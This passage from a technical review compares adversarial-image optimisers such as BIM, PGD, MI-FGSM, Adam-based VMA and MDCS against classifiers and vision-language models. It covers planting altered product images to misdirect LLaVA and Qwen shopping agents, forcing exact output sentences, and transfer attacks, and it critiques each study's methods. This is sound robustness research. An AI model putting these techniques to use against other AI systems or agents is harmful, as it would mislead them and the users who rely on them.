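On image classifiers, momentum makes little difference to an attacker who has the weights. In tests by Dong and colleagues, BIM and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception v3 100% of the time when they used its own gradients. White-box attacks on VLMs often have success rates well below 100%, which leaves more room for one update rule to beat another. But few studies have run two of these rules on the same VLM, and those that have usually changed several other things at once.

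### Shopping agents on LLaVA and Qwen

Paredes La Torre's March 2026 study of shopping agents comes closest to a direct comparison, though it covers only BIM and PGD, not MI-FGSM. The agent receives a command such as "buy a sweater" and visits an online shop built for the experiment. A program takes a screenshot, a VLM reads it and names an action, and the program carries out the click. The cycle repeats until the agent buys something or runs out of turns. Before each trial, the experimenter puts an altered product picture into the shop.

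The two VLMs were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. BIM and PGD used the gradients of the VLM under test, with ε = 16/255 and α = 1/255. A third attack, which Paredes La Torre calls spectral, used the gradients of four CLIP encoders instead, with the same perturbation budget. Each combination of model and attack had 630 trials. The last column for each model shows the drop in correct purchases, calculated from the published rates.

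| Attack | LLaVA: correct purchases | LLaVA: reported ASR | LLaVA: drop | Qwen: correct purchases | Qwen: reported ASR | Qwen: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | – | – | 98.3% | – | – |
| BIM | 47.4% | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 93.5% | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 46.2% | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 92.3% | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP spectral | 33.1% | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 84.5% | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

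The paper defines attack success rate (ASR) as the share of trials in which the agent buys the wrong product that the attacker chose, but the figures it reports are 100% minus the rate of correct purchases. On this measure, an attack that did nothing would score 9.8% on LLaVA and 1.7% on Qwen, because the agent makes some errors even on unaltered images. Those errors account for about a quarter of BIM's 6.5% on Qwen, so the drops in the rate of correct purchases are the better figures to compare.

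Subtracting the clean errors still leaves every kind of failure in the drop, so the result isn't a targeted success rate. In both worked examples in the paper's appendix, the altered picture shows a sweatshirt, and the shop also offers a pair of pants and a golf bag. Told to buy pants, the agent clicks on the golf bag and describes it as a pair of pants. This is a wrong purchase, but not of the sweatshirt the attacker was promoting. Told to buy a sweater, the agent clicks on the sweatshirt, which is the closest match in the shop and which it might well have chosen without any attack.

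An agent that picked at random among three products would buy the wrong one two-thirds of the time, giving an ASR of 66.7%. The spectral attack scored 66.9% on LLaVA. If the other trials also offered three products, this result matches random guessing, which would lead the agent to the attacker's product in only about a third of trials. Paredes La Torre does not break the errors down by product, so the figures show that the attacks confused LLaVA but not how often they made it choose the attacker's product.

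### BIM and PGD are too close to rank

PGD's reported ASR is 1.2 points higher than BIM's on both models. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for PGD's advantage runs from −4.3 to 6.7 points on LLaVA and from −1.6 to 4.0 points on Qwen. These results are compatible with a small advantage for either attack.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.2 points on LLaVA at the 5% level, an evaluator would need this many trials per attack:

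n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 7.84 · 0.498 / 0.012² ≈ 27,000

Running both attacks on the same trials would reduce the number needed. If the attacks had different outcomes on 10% of trials, about 5,400 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. That is still more than eight times the size of the experiment, and few evaluators would care about the difference.

The published margins of error may also be too narrow. Their calculation assumes that all 630 trials are independent, but the paper doesn't say how many different product pictures it used. Suppose there were 63 pictures with ten trials each, and outcomes for the same picture had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the margin on LLaVA's rates would grow from 3.9 to about 9 points. The gap between LLaVA and Qwen would still be clear, but the gap between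 the spectral attack and PGD would be less certain.

A smaller problem is that some of the reported rates don't match any whole number of correct purchases out of 630 trials. BIM's rate on LLaVA is given as 47.4%, but 298 purchases would be 47.3% and 299 would be 47.5%. The rates of 33.1%, 92.3% and 84.5% have the same problem. Some trials may be missing, or the rates may be averages over groups of different sizes. The discrepancies are only about a tenth of a point, but the 1.2-point gap between BIM and PGD is only about eight purchases.

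Paredes La Torre suggests that the random start made little difference because the loss around the clean image is fairly smooth. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The paper gives neither the number of steps nor the number of restarts. A 20-step run would put PGD at a disadvantage, since some pixel values would start too far from the edge they need to reach. But the paper says that PGD keeps the best perturbation from the whole run and doesn't say this about BIM, which could favour PGD. The two effects could cancel. Both attacks also stop early, so they may have used different numbers of gradients. BIM stops once the model is at least 95% confident in a wrong answer, and PGD stops at a confidence threshold that the paper doesn't specify.

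### Why the CLIP attack did better

The spectral attack alters a picture to maximise the cosine distance between its CLIP embedding and that of the clean picture. It works on frequencies instead of individual pixels. A discrete cosine transform expresses each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns, the attack changes the strengths of these patterns, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a picture.

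This attack provides no evidence about momentum because Paredes La Torre doesn't say whether it carries gradients from step to step. The printed update uses only the sign of the current gradient, but the implementation follows SSA-CommonWeakness, an existing method for attacking several models at once. The printed update also leaves out something the attack needs. Its cosine distance has zero slope at the clean image, so the code must add noise, transform the image or do something else to get started.

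On LLaVA, the spectral attack is also not really a transfer attack, even though the paper describes it as working without direct access to the target's weights. Its four surrogates are the CLIP encoders ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and a version of ViT-L/14 for images 336 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, as Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos note in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, and it takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, which matches the fourth surrogate. The attack therefore had the gradients of the type of encoder LLaVA uses, but not access to the language model.

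This makes the result on LLaVA less surprising. The comparison is between a loss on the image embedding and a loss on the answer, and Mei and colleagues also found that an encoder attack could damage LLaVA's captions more than a single attack through the full model. The frequency method and the use of four encoders may also have helped, so the 13-point lead over PGD can't be credited to any one of these differences.

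The Qwen Team trained Qwen2.5-VL's encoder separately, so the spectral attack on that model was a true transfer attack. It still did better than BIM and PGD at the same budget, which suggests that they missed adversarial images within that budget. If the attacks faced the same 630 trials on each model, PGD missed a successful image in at least 7.8% of trials on Qwen2.5-VL (about 49) and at least 13.1% on LLaVA (about 83). The white-box success rates therefore underestimate how vulnerable both models are.

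One possible cause is a mismatch between the image the attack optimised and the screenshot the VLM received. The formula in the paper's main text computes the loss on the altered image itself, while the one in the appendix computes it on a screenshot containing the image. If the code followed the main text, the browser and the VLM's preprocessing would have resized the perturbation after the attack had finished. For example, shrinking a screenshot from 1,344 to 336 pixels wide averages blocks of about 4 × 4 pixels, which would erase a perturbation that alternates between +16 and −16 levels from one pixel to the next. A perturbation made of coarser patterns would mostly survive. This might explain some of the spectral attack's lead on both models, but the paper does not report the loss before and after the screenshot, which would settle the question.

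Paredes La Torre regards the gap between LLaVA and Qwen as the study's main finding and attributes it to differences in architecture. The gap is far too large to be chance, and Qwen was harder to attack by these methods. But Zini and colleagues changed the meaning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions in 93.7% of trials with a smaller budget, 13/255, by attacking the encoder directly. That model is smaller, and the attacker's task was easier because the perturbation covered the whole input instead of one product in a screenshot, and any change of meaning counted as a success. In Paredes La Torre's study, the agent only had to tell a sweatshirt from a golf bag, and if the shop displayed product names, it could have read them. Qwen's low ASR on this task is therefore weak evidence that its architecture resists adversarial images in general.

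### Forcing exact sentences with Adam

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set optimisers the harder task of making VLMs write a given sentence, whatever the picture and prompt. They report that PGD failed on LLaVA. Their own attack, VMA, succeeded in about 90% of trials across LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

VMA replaces the sign step with Adam, which scales each pixel's step by the size of that pixel's past gradients. It also replaces the clip with a change of variables. For each pixel value x, on the 0 to 1 scale, the allowed interval runs from x_low = max(x − ε, 0) to x_high = min(x + ε, 1). The attacker optimises an unrestricted number z and computes the pixel from it:

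x′ = x_low + σ(z) · (x_high − x_low), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ lies between 0 and 1, so x′ stays inside the interval for every z and the attack doesn't need clipping.

The main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences, which gives 500 trials per model. Averaged over the prompts, the success rates were 94.4% on LLaVA, 89.4% on both Qwen2-VL and Phi-3, and 89.8% on DeepSeek-VL. Rates for individual prompts ranged from 78% to 100%. The 20 rates in the published table average 90.75%, not the 90.25% stated in the text. The table's rows for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are also identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

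Wang and colleagues note that string matching would suit this task, but they used GPT-4o as the judge, so the 90% is also not strictly a rate of exact matches. The May 2025 version of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* gives the judge's instructions, which are to decide whether the target output has manipulated the response. The template has places for the image, the prompt and the response, but none for the target sentence. Unless the prompt field also contained the target, the judge could only decide whether the response ignored the picture and the question. The paper's examples do show exact matches. In one, all four models describe a picture of boiling pasta with the words "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

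### Does the optimiser explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues argue that PGD fails because the probability of a whole sentence is a more complicated objective than a classifier's output, so small errors at each step leave PGD in poor local optima. They also argue that projection makes the gradient discontinuous. They use Adam to address the first problem and the sigmoid to address the second.

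The argument about projection is doubtful. PGD computes the gradient at an image already within the budget, takes a step, and only then clips off any part of the step that would leave the budget, so the clipping is not part of the gradient computation. Clipping is also continuous, since a small change to its input changes its output by at most the same amount.

The sigmoid does change the size of the steps, which may matter more. The pixel's sensitivity to z is

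∂x′/∂z = (x_high − x_low) · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

With a budget of 8/255, the interval is normally 16 levels wide. Raising z by 0.1 moves a pixel in the middle of the interval by 0.4 levels, but moves one that is 99% of the way to the upper edge by only 0.016 levels. Adam's own steps also shrink when a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. VMA can therefore settle on values between whole levels, whereas PGD with a fixed step keeps jumping back and forth around them. Getting the model to write one exact sentence may well require such fine adjustments. If so, PGD with a shrinking step might work as well.

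With the change of variables, pure black and pure white pixels never change unless the code first moves them slightly inside the allowed range. A pure black pixel has x = x_low = 0, so its z would have to start at minus infinity, where the slope of the sigmoid is zero. Pure white pixels have the same problem at plus infinity.

The loss is another possible cause. The formulas for both PGD and VMA use the gradient of the sentence's probability P instead of its logarithm. The two gradients are related by

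∇P = P · ∇log P

P is positive, so the gradients of P and its logarithm have the same signs, and PGD takes the same step with either, provided the computer can represent P. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.001 each has P = 10⁻⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores P as zero, the gradient is zero and PGD stays at the clean image. The logarithm of P is about −138, which the same format can store.

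Raw probabilities should hinder Adam even more, because it adds a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to the denominator of its step. If P = 10⁻²⁰ and log P has a slope of 0.001, the gradient of P is 10⁻²³. Dividing this by 10⁻⁸ gives a step about 10¹⁵ times smaller than intended. PGD would still take a full step, because it uses only the gradient's sign. VMA's success therefore suggests that its code uses log-probabilities or an equivalent loss, rather than the raw probabilities in the printed formula. Another error in the printed algorithm supports this explanation. It subtracts the gradient of P, which would make the chosen sentence less likely, but subtracting is correct if the code minimises a cross-entropy loss. It is unclear whether the PGD run also used that loss.

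The PGD formula also starts from the clean image, so the failed attack was BIM in the terminology used here. Wang and colleagues report the failure in one sentence and give no success rate, step size or number of steps. These omissions matter because forcing a model to output an exact sentence can take many steps. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack on OpenFlamingo took 5,000 steps to reach a success rate of 83%, and it used APGD, which clips its updates and takes sign steps. According to Fox and colleagues, an attack based on PGD in an earlier study, *Image Hijacks* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023), made a version of LLaVA output exact messages with a success rate above 80%. An attack can therefore force exact text even when it uses sign steps and projection.

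The May 2025 version of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* has no ablation (an experiment that changes one component at a time) for VMA's optimiser, sigmoid and loss, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Four attacks would be enough to separate the effects of the optimiser and the sigmoid: sign steps with a clip, sign steps with the sigmoid, Adam with a clip and Adam with the sigmoid. All four would need the same log-probability loss and the same number of gradients, but each would need its own step size, since a step in z is not measured in pixel levels. Without such a test, VMA's results are a good reason to try Adam when PGD stalls on a target sentence, but they are not evidence that Adam is better than a well-tuned PGD. They also don't cover MI-FGSM, whose momentum works differently from Adam's.

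### PGD on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues tested only untargeted PGD, but at a wide range of budgets. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQAv2. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
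| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

The last Llama figure comes from a repeated run with a clean accuracy of 41.6%. In the other runs, Llama's largest drop was 10.4 points, at 4/255.

Two results suggest that the attack was weak. At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers without seeing the picture, but an attacker with the weights should be able to find an image that makes those guesses wrong. Llama was also more accurate at 128/255 than at 4/255, although a larger limit should not make the attack less effective.

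Other white-box results on LLaVA support this. In Malik and colleagues' evaluation, 100 steps of APGD at 8/255 lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on VQAv2 to 26.3%. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a standard ViT-L/14 trained on ImageNet and still found minimal resistance to white-box untargeted attacks, so the weakness is not specific to CLIP's encoder. Fox and colleagues attacked a version with a larger language model, which might make some difference but is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 79.0% at the same budget.

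The attack's settings may partly explain its weakness. It took 5 steps of 0.5/255 at the smallest budget and up to 30 steps of 16/255 at the largest. A pixel value could therefore move at most 1.25 times the budget in the shortest run and 1.88 times in the longest. That is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the clean image, but not to cross the whole range from a random start. Five steps also leave few chances to correct a wrong direction. The models ran in 16-bit precision, which can round the small gradients of confident answers to zero.

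It is also unclear which loss the attack raised. Fox and colleagues call it the model's internal loss, and their update formula includes the image and the question but no answer. If the code computed the loss on the words of the question, the attack would have made the question harder to predict without necessarily affecting the answer. An evaluator can check for this by printing the tokens used to compute the loss.

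The scoring may have hidden some successful attacks. An answer counted as correct if it matched, contained or was part of any of the human answers. Under a plain substring test, "I do not know" would be correct whenever an annotator had answered "no", because it contains those letters. The usual VQAv2 formula doesn't accept fragments.

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust because its accuracy fell by fewer points at large budgets. But Llama had fewer points to lose, since its clean accuracy was only 42.8%. Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own setup, such as the prompt format or the preprocessing. Measured as a share of clean accuracy, the ranking depends on the budget. At 8/255, LLaVA kept 90% of its clean accuracy and Llama kept 77%. At 255/255, LLaVA kept 59% and Llama kept 75%. The experiment can't establish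 which model is more robust, because Llama's baseline was faulty and the attack on both models was weak.

### Other side-by-side results

Zhang and colleagues compared PGD with the C&W attack on InstructBLIP. Both attacks lowered the model's scores substantially when the attacker knew the test questions. With unrelated questions, both were weaker, and the model's scores were about 10 to 15 points higher. Under PGD, the model scored 57.6 when the attack used ten random questions and 42.4 when it used all 50 test questions. The choice of questions affected both methods similarly, and a comparison that gave one method better questions would have reflected that advantage rather than a difference between the optimisers.

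Many other studies use a single method. *PDA* (2026), which tests a defence for LLaVA-1.5, uses PGD as its standard white-box attack and varies the budget from 2/255 to 8/255. The defence paraphrases questions at random, and the paper notes that ordinary PGD, which computes gradients for only one sampled version, may be poorly matched to it. The paper therefore adds attacks designed for the random components, which test the defence better but don't rank the standard update rules.

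No published white-box test appears to run BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM on the same generative VLM with the same loss, step size and number of gradient computations. The closest evidence on momentum comes from Zhao, Khan and colleagues' tests, in which APGD, which uses momentum, did better than fixed-step PGD. But APGD also shrinks its steps and returns to the best image found so far, and these two features could explain all of its advantage.

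## Results on models other than the one used to make the image

The attack that does best on the model used to make the image can be the least effective on other models. Tao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier, with BIM, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's ensemble of strong white-box attacks). All three fooled ResNet-50 on at least 99.5% of images. On six other classifiers, the average success rate was 35.2% for MI-FGSM, 20.4% for BIM and 16.8% for AutoAttack.

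Unlike a white-box attack, which only needs a direction that raises the loss of one model, a transfer attack needs a direction that also raises the loss of models whose gradients the attacker never sees. Dong and colleagues added momentum to BIM to find such directions.

### How a long run fits the surrogate

The earlier two-pixel loss, a + 0.5b − 2ab, shows how extra steps can make an attack less effective on another model. If this is the surrogate's loss and the victim's is a + 0.5b, each pixel alone has the same effect on both losses, but only the surrogate's has the interaction term. FGSM goes to a = b = 1, where the surrogate's loss has fallen by 0.5 and the victim's has risen by 1.5. BIM ends at a = 1, b = −1, where the surrogate's loss has risen by 2.5 but the victim's by only 0.5, because the extra steps exploit the interaction term, which the victim's loss doesn't have.

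Momentum wouldn't help here, because MI-FGSM follows the same path as BIM on this loss. It helps when the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate varies from step to step while the part shared with other models stays the same. Suppose a pixel's gradient at each step is a shared value c plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 2c. A single gradient then has the same sign as c 69% of the time, and the sum of ten does 94% of the time. In a ten-step run with α = ε/T, BIM would move the pixel by 0.38ε in the shared direction on average, and MI-FGSM by 0.71ε. In practice, errors at neighbouring steps are similar, so the gain should be smaller.

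Dong and colleagues' 2017 results, given earlier, fit this account: from Inception v3 to Inception v4, BIM transferred less well than a single step, and momentum more than doubled BIM's success rate. Later tests found the same pattern. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of BIM steps from one to five, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Two steps were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time, but images made with four or more steps transferred less well than FGSM images. In Tao and colleagues' test from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, BIM's success rate peaked at 37.1% after 2 steps and fell to 15.5% after 20.

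Overfitting may not explain the whole fall. Both papers set α = ε/T, so adding steps also shrinks the perturbation wherever the gradient is unstable. Running BIM with larger steps and clipping the perturbation to the budget would separate the two causes.

*OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes how perturbations overfit to the surrogate when the models match images with texts. After several iterations, the perturbation concentrates on the regions most relevant to the text according to the surrogate, and hardly changes the rest. For a victim model that relies on other regions, the image is then nearly clean. Attackers often try to prevent this by averaging gradients over resized copies of the image, but when Han and colleagues increased the number of copies from one to nine, the success rate first rose and then fell.

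### Shrinking the step for each pixel

Tao and colleagues trace the instability of BIM and MI-FGSM to the sign step, which acts like a gradient step that grows as the gradient shrinks. Their remedy, mentioned earlier, is a separate step size for each pixel that can only fall. They call it MDCS (monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes) and implement it with a multiplier dᵢ. With momentum, the update is

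m(t+1) = βₜ · m(t) + ∇L(x(t), y) / ‖∇L(x(t), y)‖₁

dᵢ(t) = min{1/|mᵢ(t+1)|, dᵢ(t−1)}, with dᵢ(0) = 1

xᵢ(t+1) = Π{xᵢ(t) + αₜ · dᵢ(t) · mᵢ(t+1)}

Here m is the accumulator and βₜ is the decay factor at step t. Unrolling the second line gives

dᵢ(t) = 1 / max{1, largest |mᵢ| so far}

A pixel therefore takes a full step only when its accumulator is at a record high of at least 1. If the accumulator goes from 2 to 4 and then to 1, the pixel moves by α, α and α/4, whereas MI-FGSM would move it by α each time. If the accumulator then becomes −0.5, the pixel moves back by only α/8, which reduces the oscillation that fixed steps cause.

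The results can't have come from the formulas exactly as printed. As with NI-FGSM, dividing the gradient by its ℓ₁ norm makes its entries very small. On an image with 150,528 values, the accumulator's entries average less than 0.0001 after ten steps, so almost every multiplier stays at 1. The pixels would move by a few thousandths of a brightness level in total, and saving the image would erase the change. The attack fooled ResNet-50 every time, so the code presumably scales the gradients differently, for example by their mean absolute value.

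Tao and colleagues prove that the method converges, under these conditions:

- the loss is concave everywhere within the budget
- the gradient's ℓ₁ norm has an upper limit
- the decay factor shrinks geometrically, βₜ = βλᵗ⁻¹, with β and λ below 1
- the step size shrinks as αₜ = γ/√t

If x* is the best image within the budget and x̄ is the average of all the images along the path, then

L(x*) − L(x̄) ≤ C/√T

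for some constant C, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

Concavity is the most doubtful condition. Tao and colleagues call it mild because the allowed region is small and a successful attack has a higher loss than the clean image, but a higher loss nearby doesn't make a function concave. The two-pixel loss above rises by 2.5 within the budget and is not concave, because it curves upwards along the line b = −a. In the supplementary proof, C also grows with the number of pixel values, so the bound is too loose to be informative about ten steps on a photograph. The theorem also concerns the surrogate's loss, and getting closer to the maximum of that loss doesn't guarantee better transfer, as AutoAttack's results illustrate.

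The experiments also replace the decreasing schedule with a constant αₜ = γε/T, with γ between 2 and 4, so only the multipliers shrink the steps. For each surrogate, the table gives the average success rate on six other classifiers, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps.

| Surrogate | BIM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.4% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| VGG-16 | 29.1% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
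| ViT-B/16 | 29.1% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

Momentum raised the success rate on other models by 15 to 23 points, and MDCS added another 2 to 5. Against eight defences, including adversarial training and JPEG compression, MDCS changed MI-FGSM's success rate by between −1.2 and +3.7 points.

It is unclear how much of the gain from MDCS comes from shrinking the steps, because its nominal steps were also two to four times as long as the α = ε/T used for MI-FGSM. In the supplement, the success rate rises as γ increases from 0.25 and levels off only above 2, so step length matters. MDCS was not compared with MI-FGSM using steps of 2ε/T or 3ε/T, clipped to the budget, which would help separate the two effects.

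Shrinking the steps alone also helped little in an earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave BIM four decreasing step schedules, the same for every pixel, and transfer improved by only 2.7 to 3.0 points on average, which was still worse than FGSM or BIM with a few steps. They suggest that the last steps had become too short to matter, and they then used increasing steps with two images. They explore with ordinary sign steps on one image and move the other along the sign of the average of all gradients found so far. An average has the same sign as a sum, so the second image follows the MI-FGSM rule with μ = 1, except for normalisation and the use of gradients from the first image's path.

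### Matching images with captions

Tao and colleagues also tested image-text retrieval, with four models that score how well an image and a caption match. Two are versions of CLIP. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, pass the image and the text through a shared encoder before the final score. An attack succeeds if a correct caption no longer ranks first. The attacks used photographs from Flickr30K, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

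PGD on the image alone succeeded on 52% to 90% of images when the surrogate and victim were the same model, but on only 2% to 15% when they were different models. The table shows success rates averaged over the twelve pairs of different models.

| Attack | Changes the caption too | Usual steps | With MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 7.2% | – |
| Sep-Attack | yes | 21.7% | – |
| SGA | yes | 42.6% | 47.4% |
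| DRA | yes | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| SA-AET | yes | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Sep-Attack combines PGD with a separate attack that replaces words in the caption. The 14-point gap between PGD and Sep-Attack therefore comes from the text, and the high rates further down the table do not measure the effect of adversarial images alone. SGA, DRA and SA-AET coordinate the changes to the image and caption and use many altered copies of the image.

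MDCS adds 4 to 5 points to each of these three attacks, with the largest gains where transfer is hard. For SA-AET, the success rate for transfer from a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder to TCL rose from 25.2% to 33.4%, while the rate from ALBEF to TCL, already 96.3%, rose by 0.2 points. On COCO, the rate from a transformer-based CLIP to ALBEF rose from 57.9% to 62.8%. But these attacks normally use PGD as their optimiser, and the comparison doesn't include a version with ordinary momentum. If the MDCS versions also used momentum, as the printed algorithm does, the momentum may account for some of the gain.

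The tests in the supplement, by contrast, were white-box. Tao and colleagues attacked the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, another open VLM, and measured accuracy on TextVQA. Half of the tests added text that a separate program had read from the image. These results are more direct evidence about momentum in white-box attacks on generative VLMs than the APGD results in the previous section, but they don't include BIM.

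| Model and prompt | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 27.0% |

PGD and MI-FGSM are never more than 1.2 points apart. On classifiers, momentum had little effect on white-box success but a large effect on transfer. It seems to have little effect on white-box success for these VLMs too.

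### From a ResNet-50 surrogate to twelve VLMs

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, tested twelve VLMs on MI-FGSM images made on ResNet-50, which has no language model and shares no encoder with the VLMs. They asked each VLM to name the kind of object in the picture in one word. The attacks used a perturbation limit of 16/255, ten steps and a momentum decay factor of μ = 1.

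They explain the weak transfer of MI-FGSM by how closely its perturbation depends on exact pixel positions. If someone shifts a photograph by a few pixels, a classifier still recognises it. Liu and Wang instead kept the photograph still and shifted only the perturbation, by up to k pixels in each direction. They define local invariance as

(number of shifts that still fool the surrogate) / (2k + 1)²

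With k = 6, MI-FGSM scored 0.24, so about three-quarters of the shifts made the attack fail on the model it was made for. A VLM resizes the picture, cuts it into patches and applies different filters, so its features line up with the perturbation differently. A pattern that depends on exact positions is therefore likely to lose its effect, which lets the VLM name the right object. Qwen3-VL's answers to MI-FGSM images still match the true labels in Liu and Wang's examples.

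Their remedy, LI-Boost, replaces the gradient at each step with an average over N randomly shifted copies of the perturbation δ:

ḡ = (1/N) · [∇L(x + shift₁(δ), y) + … + ∇L(x + shift_N(δ), y)]

With N = 30, each step computes 30 gradients and feeds their average into the MI-FGSM accumulator as usual. The table gives the success rates on the six open models and the average over all twelve. BSR, a stronger attack, also uses momentum but cuts the image into blocks, which it shuffles and rotates before computing each gradient.

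| Victim | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | BSR | BSR with LI-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 26.2% | 31.2% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6% | 38.2% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.2% | 30.3% | 51.1% | 60.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 41.9% | 47.2% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 37.4% | 42.8% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.0% | 25.9% | 45.3% | 58.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 30.3% | 35.7% | 58.6% | 66.5% |

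The other six victims are closed commercial models, and MI-FGSM's average success rate on them was about the same as on the open ones.

Even with LI-Boost, MI-FGSM left the answer unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The true failure rate may be higher, because some changes, such as from "puppy" to "dog", are not mistakes, and the comparison has no random-noise row to show how often answers change without an attack. One reason to suspect this is that, with the same surrogate and settings, MI-FGSM fooled ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer classifier with a fixed list of labels, only 10.5% of the time. The VLMs may be more fragile, or their free choice of words may produce more harmless changes. The table also has no BIM row, so readers can't tell how much of the 30.3% comes from momentum.

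Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from LI-Boost. When Liu and Wang ran MI-FGSM for 300 steps, to match the 300 gradients LI-Boost uses, its transfer to other classifiers hardly improved and sometimes got worse. On Inception v3, its rate fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while LI-Boost reached 45.3%. Momentum therefore doesn't prevent overfitting in long runs, at least with μ = 1 and α = ε/T.

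However, position dependence is only part of the explanation. LI-Boost raised MI-FGSM's local invariance to 0.41 and its average success rate on nine classifiers to 47.8%. BPA, which changes how gradients flow backwards through the surrogate, had lower local invariance (0.36) but a higher success rate (69.7%).

### What attackers add to momentum

Recent transfer attacks often combine MI-FGSM with other techniques, so momentum may contribute little to a high success rate. Liu and Wang add each technique to the same MI-FGSM attack, so their experiments on classifiers help separate the effects. The table gives success rates averaged over five classifiers that were never used to make the images: FasterNet, ViT-B/16, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

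| Attack | Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 1 | 20.9% |
| with random resizing and padding (DIM) | 1 | 38.3% |
| with shuffled, rotated blocks (BSR) | 1 | 76.4% |
| with a feature loss (ILA) | 1 | 18.8% |
| with a feature loss (BFA) | 1 | 71.5% |
| MI-FGSM alone | 4 | 59.2% |
| with shuffled, rotated blocks (BSR) | 4 | 91.2% |

Adding BSR raises the average by 55 points, and using four surrogates raises it by 38. In Tao and colleagues' tests on a different set of classifiers, adding momentum to BIM raised it by 15 points with the same kind of surrogate. BSR and ensembles also require more computation, because BSR averages several copies of the image at each step and an ensemble needs a gradient from every surrogate.

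Feature losses replace the loss on the label with one on the surrogate's intermediate layers. ILA, which pushes an adversarial image's features further in the direction they have already moved, did slightly worse than the ordinary loss, but the newer BFA more than tripled the success rate.

None of these rows removes momentum, so they don't show whether it still matters when an attack uses strong transformations. Averaging over transformed copies also steadies the gradient, so momentum may add less. Shrinking steps also add less to stronger attacks. In Tao and colleagues' tests, MDCS added 0.9 points to the 95.6% average success rate of OPS, which samples many transformations. With MEF, which searches for regions where the loss is flat, MDCS left the average almost unchanged and lowered the rate on ViT-B/16 from 65.3% to 58.7%.

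Rankings also depend on the length of the run. In *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, Liang and Pun (2025) combined MI-FGSM with one transformation at a time and used images made on ResNet-50 to attack WideResNet-50 at 16/255. For each run length, the table gives the success rate at the transformation's best strength.

| Transformation | 2 steps | 500 steps |
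|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Rotation | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| Shift | 68.7% | 98.0% |
| Resizing | 68.1% | 90.3% |

Added noise is the best of the four methods after 2 steps and the worst after 500. Many papers compare attacks at about ten steps, and the method that does best there may do worse than others in a longer run.

The table also shows that long runs do not always overfit. MI-FGSM alone gained nothing from 300 steps, but with strong enough transformations it kept improving up to 500. With ViT-S/16 as the surrogate and XCiT-S as the victim, weak resizing, to no less than 90% of the image's original size, gave 57.0% after 2 steps and 55.9% after 500. When the image could shrink to half its size, the rate rose from 59.9% to 71.2% over the same steps.

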